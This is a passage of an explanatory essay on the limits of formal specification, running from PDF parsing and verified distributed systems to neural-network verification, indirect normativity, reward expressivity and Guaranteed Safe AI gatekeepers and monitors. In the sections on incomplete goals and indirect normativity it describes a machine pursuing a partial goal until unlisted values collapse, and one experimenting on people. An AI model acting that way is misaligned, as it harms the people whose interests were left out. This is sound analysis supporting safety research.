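The two failures are connected. Suppose two popular readers display the same file differently. A specification that prescribes one display makes at least one reader wrong, and its users may object that their documents have always looked fine. A specification that allows both displays matches the readers, but it doesn't guarantee that two people who need to see the same contract will. Careful writing can't remove this conflict, so somebody with authority has to choose, as the committee did for image properties, and software makers then have to follow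 the choice even for old files.

The same project also produced more encouraging evidence. *Daedalus* (2024) reports that the team defined 20 formats and built a reference implementation for PDF with the PDF Association. When testers attacked several PDF parsers, this implementation was the only one in which they found no defects. This is compatible with Dodds's verdict, because a parser can be safe and produce definite results even if other PDF readers produce different ones. A narrower definition also helps. *Caradoc* (Endignoux, Levillain and Migeon, 2016) restricted PDF to a simpler syntax with a formal grammar and found the restriction realistic when tested on real files. So an exact specification of some PDF-like format is clearly possible, but it is much harder to write one that fits the files and readers people already have.

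### Failures at the edge of verified systems

A verified system can also fail in places that its specification doesn't cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several machines: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three were in the verification tools, and eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. In more than eight months of searching, they found none in the distributed protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate.

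Most of the bugs in the shim layer came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi erased its old data snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but Chapar sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer one. Verdi also crashed in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. The code ran out of memory when one machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof hadn't covered memory use. Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang.

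One specification bug was a vacuous check in a sample program for Chapar. A user who sees a post announcing a new photo should also see the photo. If the post read "Uploaded", the program checked that the post wasn't empty. That check can't fail, so it never tested whether the photo was there.

The other was the missing exactly-once requirement in IronFleet, which its developers didn't accept as a bug. They said they knew about the omission and that linearizability, the consistency property they had proved, didn't include an exactly-once guarantee as they understood it. They responded by adding a comment to the source code. So even specialists working on a system with a formal specification can disagree about what an established technical term means.

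IronFleet's tools had a more alarming bug. If the underlying prover crashed, the build tool reported that verification had succeeded, even for a program that asserted a falsehood.

Verification still seems to have worked where the researchers applied it. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bug reports from four unverified systems over one year and found 12 in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much bigger and have more features and far more users. They cite an earlier study by Yang and colleagues that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert.

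More recent failures of fully verified programs are hard to find, but bugs have been found in hand-written implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. These bugs are weaker evidence than a failure in a verified program, because Raft's design has a formal specification but nobody had proved that the code matched it. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, published by Antithesis, attributes bugs in such programs to the step from the specification to production code, and notes that formal specifications are rarely complete. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in finding bugs that proofs miss, but it also says that writing these programs without a formal specification would have produced many orders of magnitude more bugs.

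The 1993 crash of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw, which Jackson (2018) discusses in *a new way to think about specifications*, shows how much can depend on the link between a specification and the physical world. The intended rule was to disable a landing control exactly when the aircraft was in the air. The software couldn't detect that directly, so it disabled the control when it received no signal from turning wheels. Wheels can slide on a wet runway without turning, so the software could follow its rule perfectly and still treat an aircraft on the ground as if it were flying.

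### Could more systems have specifications?

Writing the specification first would have helped in some of the cases Dodds describes. If the designers of PDF had used a formal language in 1993, they would probably have had to choose between Width and W. But software makers would still have let their programs open broken files, and Dodds doubts that most projects would gain enough to justify the cost. Clients also have trouble deciding what a specification should say. When Dodds asks them whether it should allow some behaviour, they typically answer that they have never thought about that situation. Wayne suggests letting people experiment with a product until they know what they want and verifying it afterwards. In the meantime, engineers can assume that nobody wants random crashes or security holes.

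Dodds accepts that better tools should widen the class of systems that can be specified. He says compilers and microkernels are easy to specify only with today's tools, which took half a century to develop. DaeDaLus is a small example of progress. In many file formats, a number near the beginning determines how many items follow. The standard notation for grammars can't express this in general, but DaeDaLus can. However, no notation can produce agreement among a system's users. Dodds's slides rank systems by difficulty, from cryptographic algorithms and operating systems through document formats, nuclear reactors and browsers to conversational AI, and he knows of industrial successes only in the first two groups.

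Specialists don't agree on what a specification is either. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar where some participants used "specification" only for a description of expected behaviour, while others applied it to nearly anything software developers write, including code. The organisers also wrote that little is understood about what makes a specification correct.

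A specification doesn't have to cover everything a system does. Wayne points out that a programmer can prove that a sorting function always finishes and never writes outside its memory, without proving that it sorts. Researchers have proved security properties of the small core of an experimental browser, even though nobody can specify a whole browser. Dodds himself thinks that most systems obey some formal specification for their core functions, and that problems arise in behaviour the specification doesn't cover. A partial specification is deliberately too weak, which does little harm as long as users know which behaviour it leaves open.

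How much it helps depends on whether the important part of the task is in the core. Wayne imagines a program that should distinguish parks from birds. A programmer could prove that it never crashes on any picture, but the proof would not show whether it recognises a bird.

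## Can a task be specified by referring to human judgement?

A self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians in camera images, which reach its software as grids of numbers. Nobody knows a formula over those numbers that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. People differ in size, posture and clothing, and a parked van may hide half of someone's body. Engineers therefore train a neural network on examples. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) points out that engineers use machine learning because they can't write clear requirements. Anyone who later wants to verify the network therefore has no specification to check it against.

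CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a Georgetown University research centre, is more optimistic about a similar task. It says it is relatively straightforward to describe precisely which squares of a picture contain a traffic light. This is true in English, since most people would pick nearly the same squares, though they might disagree about whether the pole counts. But the English description relies on readers already knowing what a traffic light looks like, and a verifier needs that knowledge written out.

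### Working without a definition

The simplest substitute is a list of images labelled by people. As with any set of tests, a network can pass by memorising the answers, so engineers keep some of the images out of training and measure accuracy on those. This gives a good estimate of accuracy on similar images from the same source, but very little information about accuracy in snow if all the images come from California.

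*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposes using a driving simulator instead of a list. The simulator's data show where it placed each pedestrian, and a proof could cover every scene it can generate. Somebody still has to judge whether its pedestrians are enough like real ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests training a second network to recognise a stop sign and using it in place of a definition of one. Regulators might publish such reference networks. But nobody has a specification for the reference network either, and two networks trained on similar pictures may make the same mistakes. Kreisel raised the same problem about definitions of computability, which might agree because they share an error.

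Much of the research on verifying networks avoids defining a pedestrian altogether. It asks for a local property, that small changes to an image $x$ do not change the network's answer $f(x)$:

$$\forall x'\ \big(\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \rightarrow f(x')=f(x)\big)$$

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) explains that researchers relied on such properties because they had no way to characterise a set of images like "all street scenes with a pedestrian". The property is useful against attackers who make tiny changes to an image to cause a misclassification. However, a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image satisfies it, and if the network is wrong about $x$, the property requires it to stay wrong nearby. The property can also be too strong. If distance is measured by the number of changed pixels, a small change could erase a faraway pedestrian,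 and the output should then change.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, recommend specifying the whole vehicle and leaving the recogniser without an exact specification of its own. For example, the car must keep a minimum distance $d$ from every object while it is moving:

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\text{moving} \rightarrow \text{distance to the nearest object} \ge d)$$

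Distance has an exact meaning, and under this rule a recognition error matters only if it brings the car too close to something. They think an approximate specification inferred from examples is enough for testing the recogniser.

The rule is a sensible partial specification, but a car that never moves satisfies it. It also requires the same gap from a lamp post as from a child about to step off the kerb. If the gap is large enough to keep the child safe, the car may not be able to drive down a narrow street. A better rule would treat people differently from posts, so it would again need a definition of a person.

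A proof of the rule also has to connect the measured distance with the real one. If the sensors miss someone in a dark coat, the software can calculate that the road is clear and still follow its rule, much like the landing software at Warsaw. Seshia and colleagues accept that engineers may be unable to list all the relevant variables in city traffic. They suggest identifying the assumptions the car's safety depends on and having the car monitor them as it drives.

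### What people can see

Hu and colleagues base the requirement on human performance. They argue that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. To make this exact, they had to measure how much an image can change before it affects people's decisions.

They used eight kinds of change that could cause accidents, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness. The same setting can affect two pictures very differently. For example, brightening can make a car easier to see in a dark picture but harder to see in a pale one. They therefore measured each change with an existing formula that estimates how much visual information people lose. Their scale runs from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (total loss).

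About 2,000 people recruited online looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one showed a car. The study didn't have the budget for more categories, so it has no data on pedestrians. Five people judged each picture, giving 80,000 answers across the original and altered versions. For each kind of change, the researchers found the level at which human performance dropped significantly. Accuracy held up to 0.84 on the scale for frost, but only up to 0.48 for random changes to the colours.

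These thresholds give two requirements. Within the range of changes that people tolerate, a network's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original pictures, and its answers must stay as consistent as they are under barely visible changes. None of the 13 networks in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. ResNet50, a widely used network, was about 99.5% accurate on the original pictures and 99.1% on noisy ones. The largest drop was from 99.4% to 91.3%, for a network tested on low-resolution pictures with altered contrast.

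Unlike an arbitrary $\varepsilon$, the thresholds have a justification, and a computer can test the requirements. But the requirements cover only how a change to an image affects the network, so a bad recogniser can meet them. In one of the paper's examples, a network meets the accuracy requirement by identifying a third of the pictures correctly both before and after a change in brightness. A network that never reports a car would meet both requirements. The requirements also apply to averages over many images, so a network can meet them and still fail on a particular image.

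The thresholds depend on the details of the experiment too. For frost, the accuracy threshold was 0.84 on one collection of photographs and 0.61 on another with a lower resolution. People given ten seconds per picture instead of a fifth of a second would probably have tolerated more frost, which would have made the requirement stricter. The study uses two human standards, because the labels it counts as correct came from people who had no time limit. The short exposure makes the comparison with a machine fairer, but that may not matter to someone who wants a safe car.

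*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of change and 16 categories of object. None of the 21 networks tested matched human accuracy over the full range from no change to total loss, though newer networks may do better. With one kind of noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once the loss passed 0.85. Under a requirement that stops where human vision fails, a network need not use this extra ability. But if a car could detect a pedestrian whom no human driver would see, its passengers would presumably want it to brake.

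### Explaining a network without a specification

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. One way to test their explanation is to use it in a proof that the network does its task, but then the task needs a formal specification. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose one that is easy to specify. Given four whole numbers from 0 to 63, the network must return the largest. They proved statements of the form

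$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{score}(\text{correct answer},\ \text{network's answer})\,] \ge b$$

where the average is over all inputs, the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the accuracy that the proof guarantees.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and found that these networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without using this explanation. The average is 99.92%, but the proof takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A proof that uses part of the explanation takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3%. Proofs that take only about $2^{21}$ operations guarantee 70% at best, and some guarantee almost nothing. The guarantees fall because a proof has to assume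 that every unexplained part of the network causes as much error as it could, and these worst cases compound.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should support a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. Gross and colleagues found stronger guarantees where the explanation was more faithful, meaning that it more closely matched how the network actually works.

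Later researchers wrote similar proofs for networks that learn group operations, such as finding the result of two rearrangements done in a row. These operations also have exact definitions. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to avoid writing each proof by hand by building it from a crosscoder, a tool that re-describes a network's internal activity as a list of simpler features. For a small language model that writes stories, the method gives informative guarantees for some individual layers but not for the whole model. No formula exists for whether a story is good, and even a complete proof would show only that the model predicts the text in a dataset well.

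Progress has been slow even for tiny networks with exactly defined tasks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to estimate a network's average performance from its internal structure as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs. This is a weaker goal than a proof. According to ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), matching random sampling in this way would be a major breakthrough for most of the larger models in its collection, including one with just 432 parameters. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling, but only for wide, untrained networks.

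Even when a task has no specification, researchers can prove that an explanation of a network agrees with the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that supposedly produce some behaviour. It uses a verifier to prove that, given the same input, the circuit and the full network produce outputs that differ by at most a small amount, for every input in a continuous region. For a pedestrian recogniser, this could show that a small circuit accounts for the network's answers on all images close to a given one, without any definition of a pedestrian. If the network is wrong about those images, the circuit will be wrong too. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) similarly proves limits on how much layers of language models can differ from the simpler networks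 that researchers study in their place.

An explanation can match a network's outputs without describing how the network works. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. A toy network in the paper by Hadad and colleagues shows the difference. It takes two binary inputs and always outputs the second. One component copies the second input. Two others recover it together, with one passing on the first input and the other computing whether the inputs differ. Either circuit reproduces the network's output exactly, so matching outputs can't establish which one describes the network.

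An explanation can still be useful without a formal specification. Suppose it shows that the recogniser responds to the stripes of a zebra crossing and not to the people on it. An engineer would need only an ordinary understanding of what a pedestrian is to reject that network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't plan to rely on people reading explanations. Its *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because an algorithm will use it. An algorithm can't fall back on ordinary understanding, so the standard has to be formal. The plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore includes a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, which may be slow and impractical.

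### Defining a goal by what people would approve

Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, described a function of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a procedure that would discover it. Christiano's version starts with detailed measurements of one person's brain and defines the person as the simplest program that accounts for the data. It then defines an imaginary setting in which that person has a computer of unlimited power and can think for as long as they like. The goal is whatever scoring rule the person finally enters. Nobody would have to run this procedure, because a machine could reason about the likely result, much as mathematicians reason about numbers too large to write down. Christiano thought the proposal might be the first precise goal that wouldn't lead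 to terrible results if a machine pursued it literally, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, without the mathematics. Under this proposal, a machine should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

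Like the car experiment, both proposals define the right answer as the one that certain people would give to a certain question under certain conditions. Hu and colleagues showed online workers an image for a fifth of a second and asked, "Is there a car?" Christiano's proposal is a fully formal specification because it would rank outcomes exactly, even if nobody could compute the ranking. Whether the ranking is faithful depends on how well the proposal defines the person, the conditions and the question.

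The person is difficult to define because many programs fit the same brain measurements but behave differently in new situations. Choosing the simplest program makes the definition exact, but that program might reproduce the quirks of the brain scanner along with the person. Somebody also has to decide whose brain to measure. Yudkowsky includes everyone, so he needs a rule for how much agreement is enough.

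The conditions under which people judge are harder to specify. If they are "whatever conditions make people judge well", the definition assumes a standard of good judgement, which is part of what it was supposed to supply. Concrete conditions, such as a thousand years alone with a powerful computer, avoid this circularity, but they could drive a person mad or turn them into someone whose approval we wouldn't want. "If they knew more" is also vague, because the order in which people learn things can affect what they conclude.

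The result also depends on what people are asked. They may approve of an outcome they would not choose, and they can only judge a description of it. A machine that searches for outcomes people would approve may therefore find ones whose descriptions are misleadingly attractive. Christiano's version avoids some of this risk because the person writes the scoring rule without seeing outcomes that a machine has picked. But the person must then specify good outcomes directly, which is the original problem, though with far more time and computing power than anyone has now.

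Indirect specification therefore replaces one hard problem with another, but the new one may be easier. People often trust a procedure without knowing its result, as they do when they agree to let a jury decide. The person in Christiano's scenario could also notice a mistake in the instructions and correct for it, which an ordinary formula can't do. And the definition can be short even if human values are complicated.

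Even if the definition is right, a machine would have to act before it had a good idea of what the procedure would conclude, and it might experiment on people to find out. The final ranking would presumably penalize such experiments, but a machine with poor estimates of that ranking wouldn't know by how much.

The details of the definition matter less when people's answers don't depend on them. Nearly everyone will recognise a pedestrian in a clear photograph, whether they have a second or an hour to look, so a specification that refers to human judgement works well for such images. The conditions start to matter when the pictures are frosted or blurred, and researchers can measure how much by changing the exposure time or recruiting different people. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on a thousand years of reflection. If two reasonable versions of Christiano's procedure led to different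 goals, people would have to choose between them using the judgement they have now.

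## What do the impossibility arguments prove?

Difficulties like these have led some researchers to argue that certain tasks can't be specified at all. Their arguments involve three kinds of obstacle. Sometimes one formal language can't express a task, but a richer one can. Sometimes the task is definite, but nobody knows enough about it, or about the world, to be sure that a specification is right. And sometimes there is nothing definite to specify until somebody makes a decision, because people disagree or have never considered the question.

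### Harm and information

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no formal specification can completely capture harm if harm is defined outside the specification. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy, $H$, measures how uncertain an answer is before anyone reveals it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an answer everyone already knows has an entropy of zero. Mutual information measures how much of this uncertainty disappears when one learns something else. Let $O$ be the true answer to whether a randomly chosen case is harmful, and let $S$ be the specification's answer. Young's theorem is

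$$I(O;S) < H(O)$$

where $I$ now stands for mutual information, not intent. Mutual information is the original uncertainty minus whatever uncertainty remains:

$$I(O;S) = H(O) - H(O\mid S)$$

The theorem therefore amounts to $H(O\mid S) > 0$, which means that knowing the specification's answer still leaves some uncertainty about harm.

Suppose half of all cases are harmful, and the specification is wrong 10% of the time for harmful and harmless cases alike. Before consulting it, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards, it is

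$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

so the specification supplies about 0.53 bits. If it were never wrong, no uncertainty would remain and the inequality would be false. The theorem therefore depends on showing that every specification of harm makes mistakes.

The first premise of Young's proof sketch is that harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks. The second is that a perfect specification would fully determine which cases are harmful. Together they rule out a perfect specification, but the first already assumes that something is missing, which doesn't follow from harm being external. A government's list of banned pesticides is external to a shop's software, but the software can copy the list and agree with it about every product. Young compares the limitation to Turing's result that no program can decide which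 programs eventually stop. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and Young's sketch doesn't derive one from the assumption that a perfect specification of harm exists.

A second argument starts from the ambiguity of the word "harm", which can mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage. Young calls the spread of these meanings semantic entropy, and reasons that if it is above zero, $H(O)$ is too, so a gap must remain between $H(O)$ and the mutual information. The last step doesn't follow. An entropy above zero means only that the answer isn't known in advance. The same is true of a coin toss, but writing down the result removes all the uncertainty.

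One version of the argument works. Young suggests measuring the entropy of harm by how much people disagree when they label cases. Suppose $O$ is the opinion of a randomly chosen person, and 70% of people consider a particular medical decision harmful. A specification based only on the case has no information about which person will be asked, so about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about $O$ remain however good the specification is. This limit exists because the task is to match everyone's opinion at once, which is impossible when people disagree. The argument no longer applies if somebody decides that the view that counts is the majority's, or that of a particular ethics committee.

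The theorem also assumes that every case has a true answer. In one of Young's examples, a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and Young argues that harm is too ambiguous to settle which choice is less harmful. But if harm is that ambiguous, the case may have no true answer for a specification to fail to capture. Open texture can also leave cases without a true answer, and it seems a more serious problem for specifying harm than the information gap.

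Young also proposes grading AI systems by the ratio of mutual information to entropy, with a higher ratio meaning better alignment. In the example with evenly split cases, a specification that is wrong every time gets a perfect score of 1, because reversing its answers gives the correct ones.

Young acknowledges that others could challenge the proof's assumptions. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) repeats the conclusion for concepts that are both external and ambiguous. *What is Harm?* recommends building systems that recognise when they are uncertain and keeping humans involved in oversight. This advice is reasonable even without a proof, since no one has produced a complete specification of harm.

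### What a reward can't express

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for the standard kind of reward function, called Markov, in which each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Unlike Young's theorem, their result includes an example of a task that provably no Markov reward function can specify.

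A similar task shows how this works. Suppose a hotel robot divides its time between two desks on a fixed schedule and greets guests in English (E) or French (F). The manager doesn't mind which language it uses, as long as it uses the same one at both desks. The robot has four policies (rules for choosing actions): EE and FF are acceptable, while EF and FE are not. Let $r_1(E)$ be the total reward that the robot expects for speaking English at the first desk, and define the other three totals in the same way. Because the greeting doesn't affect where the robot goes next, the value $V$ of a policy is just the sum of its totals for the two desks:

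$$V(EE)+V(FF) = r_1(E)+r_2(E)+r_1(F)+r_2(F) = V(EF)+V(FE)$$

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward function expresses the manager's request.

Abel and colleagues use the opposite of this task, in which the program must choose each of two actions in exactly one state. They show that their task remains inexpressible even if the designer can also choose how the states are connected or how much weight later rewards get. But small changes to a request can make it expressible. If the manager wanted English at one desk or more, the designer could give one point for each desk where the robot speaks it. EE would score 2, EF and FE would score 1, and FF would score 0. The acceptable policies would have different scores, but all would score higher than the unacceptable one.

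The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. The researchers ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the proportion of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know exactly where a system will operate.

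Other formal languages can express the manager's request easily. In temporal logic, where `G` means "always", it is `G English ∨ G French`. The designer can also keep using rewards and give the robot some memory. If the state records the language of the first greeting, each later greeting in that language can earn a point. The designer has to know which part of the past matters, though. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning from them is difficult.

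Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that the result also depends on what it means to express a task. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward function. So if the manager simply chose English, a Markov reward function could make that choice optimal. But programs often fail to find the optimal policy in a complicated environment. Skalse and Abate therefore require a reward function to rank every policy correctly, including the mediocre ones that training may produce.

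By that standard, most ways of combining several goals are inexpressible. A single Markov reward function can represent a combination only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes "meet a minimum level of safety, then be as fast as possible" and "do as well as possible on whichever goal is going worst". A single Markov reward function also can't express most kinds of risk aversion, such as preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, or most tasks that depend on what the program could have done, like "always be able to return to the start". These theorems keep the states and actions fixed, so they don't rule out adding memory, and they don't apply to other languages. Computation tree logic, which describes the possible futures from each state, expresses the return-to-start task as `AG EF start`, which means that from every state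 the program can reach, some path leads back to the start.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the conditions that goals must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold, and neither affirms nor rejects the hypothesis outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that these conditions exclude incomparable and incommensurable outcomes. For example, a city council may be unable to say whether a new park would be better than, worse than or as good as a new clinic, or may refuse to set any rate of exchange between them. One number per outcome can't represent this, but a partial ordering can, and partial orderings are mathematically exact. These results therefore give good reasons not to use a single reward for certain tasks, but they don't show that those tasks can't be formally specified.

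### Goals that leave something out

Even a suitable language can't help a designer include something important that they didn't think of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, assume that a machine's goal is incomplete and study what happens when the machine keeps pursuing it. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but the machine's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine can't increase every attribute forever.

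Their example is a service that recommends content online. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but only the first two are in the machine's goal. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. Suppose the service starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, and the machine gradually shifts resources from the second pair to the first:

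| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine's score rises throughout. The real total also rises at first, which would encourage the designer, but then falls below where it started.

In this example, the damage stops at 14.1. The paper's main theorem is stronger. It concludes that pursuing any fixed, incomplete goal of this kind eventually makes the person worse off than any given level. The theorem requires two conditions. The first is that certain sets of states are compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if the extra benefit from increasing each attribute shrinks towards zero relative to the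 extra resources required, provided that benefits and resource use each add up across attributes and the extra resources required never become negligible. The second condition is that at least one attribute left out of the goal can fall low enough to do that much damage.

Both conditions can fail. Suppose someone has money in two accounts and cares only about the total, but tells a machine to maximise the balance of the first. The machine moves all the money from the second into the first. This goal is incomplete but harmless, because a pound is worth the same in either account and moving it is free.

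Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the machine keeps every omitted attribute constant, so any improvement in a suitably chosen goal is a real improvement. But it is hard to make a machine protect attributes that nobody has specified. In the second, the person keeps updating the goal to include whatever matters most at the moment. In the model, this guarantees improvement if the machine changes the world slowly enough, doesn't waste resources and lets the person change its goal. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but it requires more of the person, who has to see how every attribute is changing and judge which ones now matter most and least.

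The paper assumes, rather than proves, that every goal must be incomplete, because listing everything people care about seems intractable. The obstacle here is therefore mainly a lack of knowledge, and the theorem shows how much harm this can do when a machine maximises a score. A partial specification can be much safer when it is used as a filter. For example, a programmer who proves that a sorting program stays within its memory is checking that it meets a requirement, not trying to maximise memory safety at the expense of sorting.

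### Proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using specifications to filter the outputs of powerful AI systems. A defence of the proposal, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes its three parts. A world model predicts the results of an AI system's output, a safety specification defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against the specification before the output takes effect.

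The defence replies to several critics, including Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. He says a world model will always be simplified, and the measurements it needs will never be complete. He concludes that guarantees about AI systems in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods. In his example, engineers obtained a guarantee that bugs in the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard program wouldn't make the lander fail, but the guarantee didn't cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer.

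Dickson is right that a proof applies to a model. But an inexact model can still support a guarantee if its errors are all on the side of caution. The defence gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This is vague, but if it is true and the equipment is safe at every temperature below 50, then the equipment is safe. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, because it allows everything that could really happen, and usually more:

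$$\text{actual outcomes} \subseteq \text{modelled outcomes} \subseteq \text{acceptable outcomes}$$

The safety specification can be cautious in the same way. It needs to satisfy only the first of the two inclusions that make a specification faithful, that every behaviour it allows is intended. For instance, no one can write a formula that separates harmful DNA sequences from harmless ones, but a specification could limit a DNA synthesiser to sequences on an approved list. This specification is much too strong, since it forbids a great deal of harmless research, but it isn't too weak as long as everything on the list is harmless.

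This answers the objection that models are never exact, but it doesn't show that useful cautious models exist. A verifier can prove that all the modelled outcomes are acceptable, but whether the model includes everything that could actually happen is an empirical question. Suppose a verifier has to decide when a crane may lift a load. If the model allows for winds of 200 kilometres an hour, it almost certainly includes the real wind, but the crane will never lift anything. If it allows only for winds up to 40, the crane can work on most days, but the proof doesn't cover stronger gusts. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that models can be both sound and informative enough to be useful.

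The defence offers little evidence on this point. It cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned in a simulation where three extra springs represented the bat's soft rubber. The robot beats most people, so the approximation was good enough for table tennis. But as the defence acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on the approximation's error, so the simulation isn't an example of a sound model.

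Dickson also describes the proposal as an attempt to guarantee a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that it allows for some probability of harm. A verifier might prove, for example, that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. This is a more realistic aim, but the 1% doesn't include the chance that the model itself is wrong.

The proposal's defenders also suggest a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious system if the two differ. The critic who objected to sound models says this precaution would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. Monitoring is less useful when the first sign of an error is the disaster itself, or when there is no safe state to return to.

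The proposal has had a substantial test programme since mid-2024, when Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, led at first by Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" of this kind. It has since changed direction and stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple says he expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive without that research, and thought the programme would probably have chosen none of the teams that applied.

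*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme from May 2026, reports that £18 million intended for that phase went instead to tools for AI-assisted modelling and verification. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Neither reason involves a discovery that guarantees are impossible, but the changes leave the original plan largely untested. The programme ends in late 2027.

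It will concentrate on cybersecurity first, a sensible start because programs and hardware are far easier to model exactly than people or ecosystems. Even a commenter who thought most of the original proposal wouldn't be ready in time expected AI to help secure software. Ammann also wants to verify systems that help balance electricity grids, manage supply chains and design clinical trials. Verifying those depends more on the model of the outside world.

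Ammann writes that as AI systems do more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One kind of specification the programme wants to support would limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. To use it, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful and how much risk is acceptable, and the programme is looking for ways to involve the people affected.

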